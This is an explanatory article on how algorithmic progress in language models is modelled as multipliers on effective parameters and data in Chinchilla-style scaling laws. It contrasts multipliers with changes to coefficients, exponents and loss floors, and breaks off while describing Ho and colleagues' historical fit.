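# Algorithmic progress as a multiplier on model size and data in scaling laws, and what that choice assumes

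## Scaling laws and the idea of effective parameters, data and compute

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a language model's performance from its size and the amount of text it is trained on. Researchers fit the formula to results from training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Developers use scaling laws to plan expensive training runs, and forecasters use them to estimate how much of the improvement in AI comes from larger training runs and how much from better methods. The contribution of better methods is called algorithmic progress, meaning the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Most estimates of algorithmic progress also include improvements in training data. The standard scaling law has no term for algorithmic progress, so researchers usually add a multiplier, which treats a better method as though it gave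 the model more parameters, or the training set more text, than it actually has.

A neural network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and N is how many there are. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and D is the number of tokens used in training. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its cross-entropy loss, L, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. Loss is measured in nats, and a loss of 2 nats means that the network gave the correct token a probability of about 13.5 percent (e^−2), on a geometric average.

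Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out a rule of thumb for the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Running one token through the network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Computing the corrections to the parameters takes about twice as many again. That makes 6N operations per token, and for a whole training run

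C ≈ 6ND.

The rule holds for dense transformers, in which every parameter works on every token.

### The formula and its constants

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. (They also checked the rule for compute against a full count of operations in six models, and the two agreed to within 10 percent.) To the final losses they fitted

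L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the irreducible loss. Language is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal predictor would sometimes give the next word a low probability, and E should correspond to the entropy of natural text. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, because a transformer with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor even after perfect training. The third is the penalty for finite training, because the model trains for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The coefficients A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as parameters and data grow. With these constants, both shrink slowly. Halving the parameter term takes 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as many tokens.

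Two models from the same paper illustrate the formula. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or 1.99. Chinchilla used about the same compute but had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or 1.94. Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on, and Chinchilla beat it across a wide range of tests. For any compute budget, some split between N and D gives the lowest loss, and these lowest losses form the compute-optimal frontier. Minimising the formula subject to 6ND = C shows that the reducible loss (the part above E) is proportional to C^−γ along the frontier, where γ = αβ/(α + β), or about 0.15 for the constants above.

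The constants have since changed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-fitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from a published figure and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. They traced the error in the original fit to rounding and to an optimiser that had stopped too early. At Chinchilla's scale, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which is what Chinchilla used. The 2022 constants are therefore fine for worked examples but unsafe for planning a training run. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that even a well-fitted formula predicts the loss of larger models less accurately the further their compute exceeds that of the runs used for the fit.

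### Effective parameters, effective data and effective compute

Any such set of constants applies to one recipe, meaning one combination of architecture, training procedure and data. Kaplan and colleagues warned early on that some of their constants depended on the vocabulary and on how text was split into tokens, and so had no fundamental meaning. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to models trained on C4, a public collection of web text, with the two exponents constrained to be equal. The fit gave an irreducible loss of 1.87 and an exponent of 0.353. A larger change of recipe can greatly shift the best split between model size and data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it token by token. It found exponents similar to those of ordinary models, but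 the best split used 2.2 to 6.7 times more training data than Chinchilla's rule.

A lab with a new training recipe can always refit the scaling law's five constants, but this takes many training runs and doesn't produce a single measure of how much better the new recipe is. Nobody did these runs for most older models.

The multiplier gets round this by keeping the constants of an old recipe, the reference algorithm, and changing the inputs. Suppose that under the new recipe N parameters do the work that q_N·N parameters did under the old one, and that D tokens do the work of q_D·D tokens. Then

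L = E + A/(q_N·N)^α + B/(q_D·D)^β.

The product q_N·N is the number of effective parameters, and q_D·D is the effective data. A multiplier of 1 means no improvement.

With Chinchilla's size and training set again, but an imaginary recipe for which q_N = 2 and q_D = 3, the predicted loss drops from 1.94 to 1.88. The old recipe would reach exactly this loss with 140 billion parameters and 4.2 trillion tokens. The new model still has 70 billion parameters and takes about 5.9 × 10^23 operations to train. To match it, the old recipe would need 3.5 × 10^24 operations, six times as many.

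That six is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new method's performance. Effective compute is physical compute times this gain, so the imaginary run has an effective compute of 3.5 × 10^24 operations, measured against the old method.

The gain is 2 × 3 in this example, and under the formula it always equals q_N·q_D when both recipes split their compute optimally. If N′ = q_N·N and D′ = q_D·D, then minimizing the new recipe's loss subject to 6ND = C is the same problem as minimizing the old recipe's loss subject to 6N′D′ = q_N·q_D·C. The new recipe therefore reaches the same loss with budget C as the old recipe does with budget q_N·q_D·C, whatever C is. The gain is the same at every budget because the formula multiplies N and D by constants. This is not evidence about real improvements, some of which help large models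 more than small ones.

The derivation also assumes that training with the new recipe still takes 6ND operations. This does not hold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network on each token. Some of the earliest loose uses of the "effective" vocabulary were about these models. Hoffmann and colleagues described them as having a large "effective model size" for the number of operations they use. They also noted that letting a model look up passages in a database effectively increased the number of tokens it saw in training, by a factor of about ten in one case.

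Forecasters use effective compute to put growth in physical compute and improvements in methods on one scale. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the physical compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly 10,000 times that of GPT-2. It estimates that better pretraining methods gave a threefold gain per year over four years, or a factor of about 80. Multiplying the two gives GPT-4 about 800,000 times the effective compute of GPT-2.

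### From a fixed target to a fitted law

The practice of multiplying the two factors goes back to work on image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared later networks with AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off modern interest in the field. AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of later networks until each one reached that score, and counted the operations. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same years.

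The gain of 44 was the product of two factors. EfficientNet, the 2019 network, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet, and each pass took half as much compute. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took over twice as much compute, for a net gain of about four.

Hernandez and Brown defined effective compute by asking how much more compute it would have taken to reach the capabilities of 2018 by scaling up the methods of 2012. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between those years. They multiplied this by the 25-fold efficiency gain they had measured up to 2018 to get a 7.5-million-fold increase. They rightly called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest, because the 25 comes from one task, at a level of performance that a 2012 network could reach, and the calculation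 applies it to the largest systems of 2018, which played games and processed language. They thought 25 was probably too low, partly because machine translation had progressed faster and partly because their method does not capture the advances that first made a capability possible.

The measured gain also depends on the exact accuracy target. AlexNet trains for 90 passes through the training data, but it reaches 78.8 percent, almost its final score, after 62. Hernandez and Brown calculated that if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30 instead of 44.

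Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected to fixed targets mainly because of this dependence. They estimated how quickly the required compute halved at several levels of accuracy, this time counting only the network's first guess. The halving time was 7.72 months at 60 percent accuracy, 7.46 at 70 percent, 6.71 at 80 percent, 5.35 at 84 percent and 0.67 (about three weeks) at 88 percent. At the highest accuracies, old designs may need almost unlimited compute to reach the target, so nearly all of the progress counts as algorithmic. The algorithmic share is smaller for an easy target, because old designs can reach it with a modest increase in compute.

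Their alternative was to drop the target and fit one formula to a whole collection of published image classifiers. In this formula, the logarithm of effective compute is the sum of a constant, a term for actual compute, and a term that grows by a fixed amount each year. That yearly addition to the logarithm multiplies effective compute by a fixed factor each year, so the date determines the multiplier. The formula for effective data has the same form. For accurate classifiers, the predicted error rate is then roughly the sum of a compute term and a data term. This is much like the law for language models, except that it uses compute instead of parameter count because compute fitted better.

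In the fit, effective compute doubled every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Effective data grew by about 38 percent a year, with an interval of −47 to 134 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that algorithmic progress in vision had been mostly "compute-augmenting" and only slightly "data-augmenting". The compute finding is better supported than the data finding, because their dataset was small enough that they needed prior assumptions to keep the data-scaling parameters realistic. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) later applied the method to text, with multipliers on N and D.

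The name "compute-equivalent gain" comes from a neighbouring problem. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. One technique might add ten points on a mathematics test and another ten points on a knowledge test, and there is no obvious exchange rate between the two. Their common currency was training compute:

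1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach that second result.
4. The gain is C′/C.

If a technique helps as much as training with five times the compute, its gain is 5. Every training run in the comparison should split its compute optimally between model size and data, but the runs that produced published models often did not.

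Davidson and colleagues pointed out that the gain could equally well be defined as how much less compute the improved model needs to match the old one. The 44-fold fall for AlexNet is measured this way. The two definitions agree only when the gain is the same at every scale. A large gain can also mean that extra compute barely improves performance on the chosen test. For extra training on scientific text combined with a majority vote over many answers, they estimated a gain of 6 on a set of school-level word problems and 1.2 million on a harder set of competition problems. They considered some of these estimates implausible and blamed their extrapolation, which assumed a simple linear relation between performance and the logarithm of compute.

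### The parallel in economics

Economists had used the same device for decades. In growth accounting, they estimate how much of an economy's output growth can be explained by growth in capital and labour, and attribute the rest to technology. The yearly term in the vision study likewise captures whatever improvement the growth of compute and data leaves unexplained, including the effects of anything else that changed over those years. Economists have recently borrowed from AI research as well. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) uses the pace of algorithmic progress to adjust its estimate of American AI production for quality.

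The closest match to effective parameters and effective data is what economists call factor-augmenting technical change. Solow (1967), in *Some Recent Developments in the Theory of Production*, began with output as a general function of two inputs and the state of technology, Q = F(X, Y; T). He then narrowed it to

Q = F[a(T)·X, b(T)·Y],

in which technology acts only by making each input count for more. If a rises by 5 percent and b by 10 percent, one unit of each input does what 1.05 and 1.10 units did before. With X as parameters and Y as tokens, a and b are q_N and q_D.

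Solow gave two warnings about this form that also apply to scaling laws. He called it an error to read a rise in a as an improvement in X itself, because an improvement specific to one input may appear in a, in b or in both. By the same reasoning, a better architecture need not show up only in q_N, nor cleaner text only in q_D. He also warned that the form is narrow. It gives researchers two definite functions to estimate, a and b, but excludes some kinds of change. Solow's examples included changes in the exponents of the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in which output is a product of inputs, each raised to a fixed power. The multipliers in a scaling law similarly leave its exponents, α and β, unchanged.

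## How a multiplier differs from a new coefficient, exponent or loss floor

In the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, a new training method could shrink a coefficient (A or B), raise an exponent (α or β) or lower the irreducible loss, E. Multiplying N or D by a constant greater than 1 is equivalent to shrinking a coefficient. It can match the effect of a higher exponent at only one scale, and it cannot match the effect of a lower floor once the loss falls below the old floor. All of these descriptions may fit equally well at the scale where researchers measured an improvement, but they predict different losses at the other scales where forecasters use them.

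The example is again Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens). The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published give it a parameter term of 0.0835 nats, a data term of 0.1632 and a loss of 1.937.

### A multiplier and a smaller coefficient are the same change

With a parameter multiplier q_N, the parameter term becomes A/(q_N·N)^α. A power of a product is a product of powers, so

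A/(q_N·N)^α = A/(q_N^α · N^α) = (A·q_N^−α)/N^α.

The last expression is the original term with a smaller coefficient. Doubling Chinchilla's effective parameters is therefore equivalent to multiplying A by 2^−0.34, or 0.79, which reduces it from 406 to 321. The parameter term falls from 0.0835 to 0.0660, lowering the loss by about 0.018. Doubling the effective data is equivalent to reducing B from 411 to 338, and lowers the loss by about 0.029. Doubling the data lowers the loss more because Chinchilla's data term is about twice as large as its parameter term.

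The two descriptions predict the same loss for every combination of N and D. A lab that trained a thousand models with the new recipe could estimate A·q_N^−α very precisely, but not A and q_N separately. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, writes the equation behind the best-known estimate for language models in both forms. In one, N and D are multiplied by q_N and q_D, while in the other they are plain counts and the two coefficients shrink over time.

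What gives q_N a value is the choice of a reference algorithm. If A_old is the coefficient under the old recipe and A_new is the coefficient under the new one, with the same exponent, then

q_N = (A_old/A_new)^(1/α).

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, used the equivalent relation for data. They studied how best to use a small, fixed amount of text when compute is plentiful, and scored each recipe by how many times as much text the standard recipe would need to match it. Their best recipe averages the predictions of many large models, and it had a data multiplier of 5.17 at 200 million tokens. When they fitted a curve of loss against dataset size for each recipe, the exponents all fell between 0.23 and 0.24 and the floors between 1.89 and 1.96. The recipes therefore differed mainly in their coefficients, and Kim and colleagues concluded that the gain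 should persist with more data. With an exponent of about 0.235, a multiplier of 5.17 corresponds to a coefficient about a third smaller. Each curve rests on only four dataset sizes, the largest 1.6 billion tokens, and many of the points are extrapolations to infinitely large models.

If a multiplier and a new coefficient describe the same change, the main advantage of the multiplier is that it expresses progress in terms of a resource. A coefficient is hard to interpret because its size depends on the units. Kim and colleagues counted parameters in billions, and the parameter term in one of their fits is 0.05/N^1.02. Counting single parameters instead would turn the 0.05 into roughly 75 million without changing the curve. A doubling of effective parameters means the same thing in any unit, and a developer can work out what it would cost to train a model twice as large. Multipliers on N and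 D can also be combined into one multiplier on compute, while there is no obvious way to combine a fall in A with a fall in B.

The conversion depends heavily on the exponent. Suppose a new recipe shrinks the data coefficient by 10 percent. This is equivalent to a data multiplier of 0.9^(−1/0.37), or 1.33, if the data exponent is 0.37, and a multiplier of 14 if the exponent is 0.04. Whitfill points out that controlled experiments put the exponent at around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04 from a historical collection of models. The fall in loss is the same in both cases, but extra data reduces loss much less when the exponent is small, so matching that fall takes far more data.

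### How the two multipliers combine into a gain in compute

The new recipe behaves like the old one with q_N·q_D times the budget, so the compute-equivalent gain is q_N·q_D if developers choose N and D separately for each recipe.

Choosing afresh usually means changing the physical size of the model. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the best model size for a budget C under the old recipe:

N_old = G·(C/6)^a, with a = β/(α + β),

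where G depends only on the coefficients and exponents. With their constants, a is about 0.45. Under the new recipe, the same formula gives the best number of effective parameters at the enlarged budget:

q_N·N_new = G·(q_N·q_D·C/6)^a.

Dividing by q_N, and then by the old formula, leaves

N_new/N_old = q_D^a / q_N^(1−a).

The number of tokens changes by the inverse of this ratio, because the physical budget is the same. If q_N doubles, the best model has 0.68 times as many parameters as before and trains on 1.46 times as many tokens. If q_D doubles, the best model has 1.37 times as many parameters and trains on 0.73 times as many tokens. The best allocation uses less of whichever input has become more productive. Doubling q_N, for example, shrinks the parameter term, so the developer can reduce loss further by shifting some of the budget to data.

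Chinchilla's split between parameters and tokens is slightly off the best one, at least under the 2022 constants. For its budget of 5.9 × 10^23 operations, the best split is about 32 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.930 instead of 1.937. Starting from that split, doubling either q_N or q_D lowers the loss to 1.906 once the developer has re-chosen N and D. The old recipe would need twice the compute to reach the same loss.

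The equality fails if N and D stay where they were. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, doubling q_N gives a loss of 1.919, and doubling q_D gives 1.908. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, worked out how much compute the old recipe needs to reach a loss L when it splits its budget optimally:

C = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5.

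By this formula, the old recipe needs 4.9 × 10^23 operations to reach Chinchilla's original loss. It needs 8.0 × 10^23 to match the run with doubled effective parameters and 1.1 × 10^24 to match the run with doubled effective data. The improvements are therefore equivalent to 1.6 and 2.2 times as much compute, although the product rule gives 2 for both. Doubling effective data helps more because, under these constants, Chinchilla has too many parameters for its amount of text.

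With N and D fixed, there is also a limit to how far a single multiplier can lower the loss. However large q_N becomes, Chinchilla's data term of 0.163 remains, so the loss cannot fall below 1.853. The old recipe could reach that loss with about 15 times the compute it needs for Chinchilla's original loss, so even an infinite parameter multiplier is worth no more than that increase in compute.

The product rule fails off the frontier. An old-recipe run with q_N·N parameters and q_D·D tokens matches the new run's loss, but the old recipe could usually reach that loss with less compute.

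If the multipliers grow steadily over time, their growth rates add, by the product rule. Suppose effective parameters double every 12 months and effective data every 24 months. Effective compute then doubles one and a half times a year, or once every eight months. Ho and colleagues added the rates this way to get their main estimate of the doubling time, 8.4 months. When they repeated the calculation with N and D scaled optimally, the result barely changed, to 8.6 months.

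### One factor on both error terms

A method might also shrink both penalties by the same percentage:

L = E + h·(A/N^α + B/D^β), with h below 1.

Multiplying the whole sum by h does not change which N and D minimize it for a given budget. This is the scaling-law counterpart of what economists call neutral technical change, which raises output without altering the best mix of inputs.

The gain in compute follows from the product rule. A factor of h on the parameter term is a multiplier q_N = h^(−1/α), and a factor of h on the data term is a multiplier q_D = h^(−1/β). Their product is

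q_N·q_D = h^−(1/α + 1/β) = h^−((α+β)/αβ).

With the 2022 constants, the power is 2.94 + 3.57, or about 6.5. A 10 percent cut in reducible loss (h = 0.9) is equivalent to 1.36 times the effective parameters and 1.46 times the effective data, a compute gain of about 2. It would lower Chinchilla's loss from 1.937 to 1.912. The gain is the same at every budget, even for a run off the frontier, because both error terms shrink by the same factor however compute is split between parameters and data.

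A small improvement in loss can therefore be equivalent to a large increase in compute, again depending on the exponents. The corrected constants from Besiroglu et al. (2024) give a power of about 5.6, so the same 10 percent cut is equivalent to using 1.8 times as much compute.

A given cut in the error terms is worth much more compute when the exponents are much smaller, as in Ho and colleagues' estimate of the transformer's contribution. Their model multiplied both error terms by a common factor for transformers but not for other architectures. Their formula had no floor, so the factor applied to the whole loss, which it cut by 4.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 3.0 to 7.0 percent). Under the 2022 constants, such a cut would be worth only 1.36 times the compute. Ho and colleagues valued it at 7.2 times, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The exponents in this version of their model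 were 0.079 for parameters and 0.029 for data, which makes the power about 47 instead of 6.5. Applying that power directly would give a gain of about 9, but the 7.2 is a median over 100 resampled versions of the dataset. At a budget a thousand times smaller, their estimate was 6.6, so the gain was nearly constant, as expected from the form of the equation.

### How a changed exponent makes the gain depend on compute

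A higher exponent makes the loss fall faster as compute grows, so the new method pulls further ahead. To find the gain, let the reducible loss along the compute-optimal frontier be A1·C^−a1 for the old method and A2·C^−a2 for the new one, with the same floor for both. Here A1 and A2 are coefficients on compute, not on parameters. Suppose the old method has a budget of C. The new method matches it with a budget C_new for which

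A2·C_new^−a2 = A1·C^−a1.

Solving for the new budget gives

C_new = (A2/A1)^(1/a2) · C^(a1/a2),

and the gain is

C/C_new = (A1/A2)^(1/a2) · C^(1 − a1/a2).

If the exponents a1 and a2 are equal, the gain does not depend on C, the old method's compute. If a2 is larger than a1, the gain grows as a power of C.

One could just as well start from the new method's budget and ask how much compute the old method would need to match it. The same steps then lead to

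C_old/C = (A1/A2)^(1/a1) · C^(a2/a1 − 1),

where C is now the new method's budget. This is also a power of compute, but a steeper one.

Suppose an old method has an exponent of 0.15, a new one has an exponent of 0.18, and the two perform equally well at 10^20 operations. If the old method spends 10^26 operations, the new method can match it with 10^25, a gain of 10. If the new method spends 10^26, the old method needs 1.6 × 10^27 to match it, a gain of 16. Both figures correctly describe how much better the new method is "at 10^26", so anyone publishing a gain needs to state which method has that budget.

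Papers differ on whether they express the gain as a function of the old method's compute or the new method's. Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with a budget of C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with C. They use "multiplier" only for the function's value at a particular budget. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, also plot gains against the old method's compute. *LeRoPE* (2026), which tests a new way of encoding token positions, starts from the new method's budget and divides the compute the baseline would need to match it by the compute the new method used.

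Measured differences in exponents can be large enough for the choice to matter. Gundlach and colleagues fitted compute exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs, an older type of network, and 0.093 for transformers. With these exponents, the gain grows as C^0.28 if C is the LSTM's compute budget, and as C^0.39 if C is the transformer's.

When the gain is plotted against compute, a flat line indicates a new coefficient and a rising line indicates a new exponent. Chen and colleagues found both patterns in one set of experiments. Making a standard transformer deeper and narrower gave a gain of about 1.08 at every budget they tested. A version that adds layers partway through training had a gain of 1.30 at 10^18 operations and 1.55 at 10^20. On a second dataset, they estimated its gain as 1.6 at 10^20 and, by extrapolation, 2.7 at 10^25. These last two figures imply that the gain grows roughly as C^0.045,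 which requires an exponent only about 5 percent higher than the standard transformer's. That difference is hard to notice on a plot of loss, but it raises the gain by about two-thirds over a 100,000-fold increase in compute.

To measure the function, researchers have to estimate the baseline's compute at losses between those of the models they trained. *LeRoPE* notes that joining two training runs with a straight line overstates the gain, because the true curve lies below the line. For example, if two baseline runs are ten times apart in compute, on a frontier with the 2022 exponents, a new model trained with the smaller run's compute might reach the loss that the baseline would reach with 3 times as much. The true gain is then 3, but a straight line gives 5.7, and a line drawn against the logarithm of compute gives 3.3. Researchers can instead fit a scaling law to the baseline and solve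 it for compute. In *LeRoPE*'s experiments, where the gains were only 3 to 5 percent, this method and interpolation on a logarithmic scale agreed to within 0.009.

### Where the two curves cross

The description of an improvement as "a higher exponent with the same coefficient" is incomplete because its meaning depends on the units.

Suppose a new method raises Chinchilla's parameter exponent α from 0.34 to 0.35 while A stays at 406.4. The parameter multiplier that would have the same effect satisfies

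A/(q_N·N)^0.34 = A/N^0.35.

Cancelling A and solving gives q_N = N^(0.01/0.34), or N^(1/34). The multiplier is 1.8 for a model with 0.7 billion parameters, 2.1 for one with 70 billion and 2.4 for one with 7 trillion. A researcher who measured the multiplier at 70 billion parameters and assumed it was constant would overestimate it for the smaller model and underestimate it for the larger one.

These multipliers are all large because the two curves meet at a very small model size. When N is 1, N^α is also 1, whatever the exponent, so two curves with the same coefficient always meet at one unit of N (the pivot). Here the pivot is a model with a single parameter, so the curves separate over almost eleven factors of ten by the time N reaches 70 billion parameters.

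Now count the parameters in billions. The old curve is the same as before, but its coefficient is 0.354 instead of 406.4, and its pivot is a model with 1 billion parameters. Raising α to 0.35 with this coefficient fixed gives a very different improvement:

| Parameters | Multiplier, pivot at 1 parameter | Multiplier, pivot at 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 70 billion | 2.1 | 1.13 |
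| 7 trillion | 2.4 | 1.30 |

The same change in the exponent lowers Chinchilla's loss by 0.018 in one case and by 0.003 in the other. With the pivot at 1 billion, the new method is slightly worse for the smallest model. In both columns, the change in the exponent raises the multiplier by a factor of about 1.145 for each hundredfold increase in model size. The multiplier's overall level depends entirely on the pivot.

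A pivot at one parameter has no physical meaning. The formula predicts a parameter term of 406 nats for a one-parameter model, while guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8 nats. No one has evidence that two real methods would perform equally well at that size.

The choice of pivot has a large effect on estimates of historical progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that language-model training had become 3,360 times more efficient by 2023, at that year's typical budget for notable models, and most of this gain came from the difference in exponents between LSTMs and transformers. They tested the estimate by making that difference 25 percent larger or smaller. With the coefficients fixed, which puts the pivot at a single operation, the estimated gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times. They then put the pivot at 10^16 operations, within the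 range of their experiments, so that the altered curve still passed through the loss they had measured there, and the gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The second range is more meaningful because the first includes curves that contradict the measurements. It is still wide because the estimate extrapolates over a factor of about a million in compute.

Writing the scaling law in terms of C/C0, where C0 is a stated base budget, makes the pivot explicit. Chen and colleagues do this, setting C0 to the budget at which they tuned the standard transformer. Their coefficient is then the reducible loss at C0, which an experiment can check, and comparing coefficients shows which method is better at that budget.

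### A lower floor

The remaining possibility is a change in E. Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues (2025), in *SNOO*, give a general formula for the gain, which allows two methods to differ in coefficient, exponent and floor all at once. With floors E1 and E2, and C as the new method's budget, it is

gain = (1/C) · [(A2·C^−a2 + E2 − E1)/A1]^(−1/a1).

The expression A2·C^−a2 + E2 is the new method's loss, and subtracting E1 gives the difference between that loss and the old floor. If the new floor is lower than the old one, this difference reaches zero at some finite compute budget, where the gain becomes infinite. Beyond that budget the formula has no meaningful answer, because the old method cannot reach the new method's loss with any amount of compute. Finite multipliers on parameters and data also cannot take the loss below E, because A/(q_N·N)^α and B/(q_D·D)^β are always positive.

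Suppose a new method lowers the loss floor E from 1.69 to 1.65 and changes nothing else. With Chinchilla's compute budget and the best split between model size and data, the compute gain is a factor of 3.3. With 100 times that budget it is 15, and with 10,000 times it is about 1,900. At roughly 7 × 10^28 operations, the new method reaches a loss of 1.69, the old floor, and the gain becomes infinite. A researcher who measured the gain only at Chinchilla's budget could easily report a threefold gain in compute.

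Kim and colleagues found a real case of this with the amount of data fixed. They trained single models of increasing size on the same 200 million tokens, and the loss approached a limit of 3.43. They then trained several models with 300 million parameters each and averaged their outputs. As the number of models grew, the loss approached 3.34, and three were enough to get below 3.43. According to the fitted curve, no single model could match those three at any size, so the averaging has no finite parameter multiplier. The limit of 3.43 is extrapolated from four model sizes, though it moved by at most 0.02 when Kim and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds.

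This limit differs from E because it also includes the penalty for having only 200 million tokens. In the standard formula, the loss approaches E + B/D^β as N grows. A data multiplier can lower that limit but a parameter multiplier cannot, so Kim and colleagues expressed their improvements as savings in data. A floor that appears when only model size grows may therefore disappear when the comparison uses data instead.

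Better training methods may seldom lower E. Kim and colleagues argue that if two methods would both become ideal predictors given unlimited data and compute, their losses should both approach the entropy of the text. Gundlach and colleagues also treat the floor as a property of the dataset, and their fits gave values close to 1.9 for LSTMs and for both old and new transformers. A method could still lower the floor by removing a hard limit on what the network can use. For example, a model that reads only the previous 100 tokens cannot use information from earlier in a document, however large the model becomes, so a model with a longer context can have a lower floor. Changing the test text or its tokenization also changes E, but then the two losses are no longer on the same scale.

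It is hard to tell a change in the floor from a change in the exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports two fits to the same training runs. The compute exponent was 0.044 with the floor set to zero and 0.065 with a fitted floor of about 0.99. The difference of 0.021 is nearly as large as the gap that Gundlach and colleagues found between LSTMs and transformers, so exponents from different studies are not comparable unless the studies treat the floor the same way. Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem within their own comparison by using one floor for every architecture, as did Chen and colleagues.

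Letting each method have its own floor is more flexible, but it requires more data points. Kallusky and colleagues used their general formula to compare a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) with a standard one. In their openly reproducible experiments, the gain rose from 1.4 at the smallest budget to 1.69 at the largest. But these experiments covered only four model sizes, and each curve had three constants to fit, so it is hard to tell whether the coefficient, the exponent or the floor changed. The researchers warned that a fit to so few points could be unreliable, and called the trend preliminary.

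The table lists the five kinds of change and shows how an example of each affects Chinchilla's predicted loss when N and D stay fixed.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Effect on Chinchilla's loss | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter multiplier q_N (same as a smaller A) | q_N at every budget, if N and D are re-chosen | Falls by 0.018 for q_N = 2 | The method makes parameters count for more by the same factor at every model size |
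| Data multiplier q_D (same as a smaller B) | q_D at every budget, if N and D are re-chosen | Falls by 0.029 for q_D = 2 | The method makes tokens count for more by the same factor at every dataset size |
| Common factor h on both error terms | h^−6.5 at every budget, with the 2022 constants | Falls by 0.025 for h = 0.9 | Both penalties shrink by the same percentage at every scale |
| Higher exponent | Grows as a power of compute | Falls by 0.018 if α rises to 0.35 with the pivot at one parameter, or by 0.003 with the pivot at 1 billion | The advantage keeps growing with scale, and the pivot is known |
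| Lower floor E | Grows without limit and becomes infinite at a finite budget | Falls by 0.04 if E drops to 1.65 | Some losses are out of the old method's reach at any scale |

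## Fitting the multipliers to a decade of language models

Ho and colleagues estimated how fast the multipliers have grown by fitting them to language models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is still the standard historical estimate, but the overall rate is better supported than its split between effective parameters and effective data, which cannot be determined from these data. The data are also only weak evidence for preferring multipliers to changing exponents. The 8.4-month estimate depends on scaling exponents far smaller than those found in controlled experiments.

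These figures come from the March 2024 version. Ho and colleagues rechecked their data and corrected errors for the version published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Their estimate of the doubling time of effective compute fell to 6.1 months, with a 90 percent interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. They considered the change well within the uncertainty they had reported, and the abstract still gives a halving time of about eight months. Epoch AI, the research organisation where several of them worked, uses the March figures in its summary of the study.

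### The data and the equation

Ho and colleagues measured performance by perplexity, which is e^L, because researchers had reported it for a decade. They used three collections of text: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. The first two consist of Wikipedia articles and share the same test text, but WikiText-103 has a much larger training set and vocabulary. Penn Treebank is an older collection of newspaper text. They gathered over 400 models from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. For 231 of these, they had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training set size that the formula requires. Just under half were transformers, and most of the others were recurrent networks such as LSTMs.

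Some papers reported many similar models, so the main fit used at most three from each, which removed about 50 more. The researchers also left out models that look up text in a database, were trained on a larger model's outputs, or had parameters pruned, because they expected such models to scale differently.

With t for the number of years since a reference date, their equation is

L = A_b/(q_N·N)^α + B_b/(q_D·D)^β,

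where q_N = e^(g_N·t) and q_D = e^(g_D·t).

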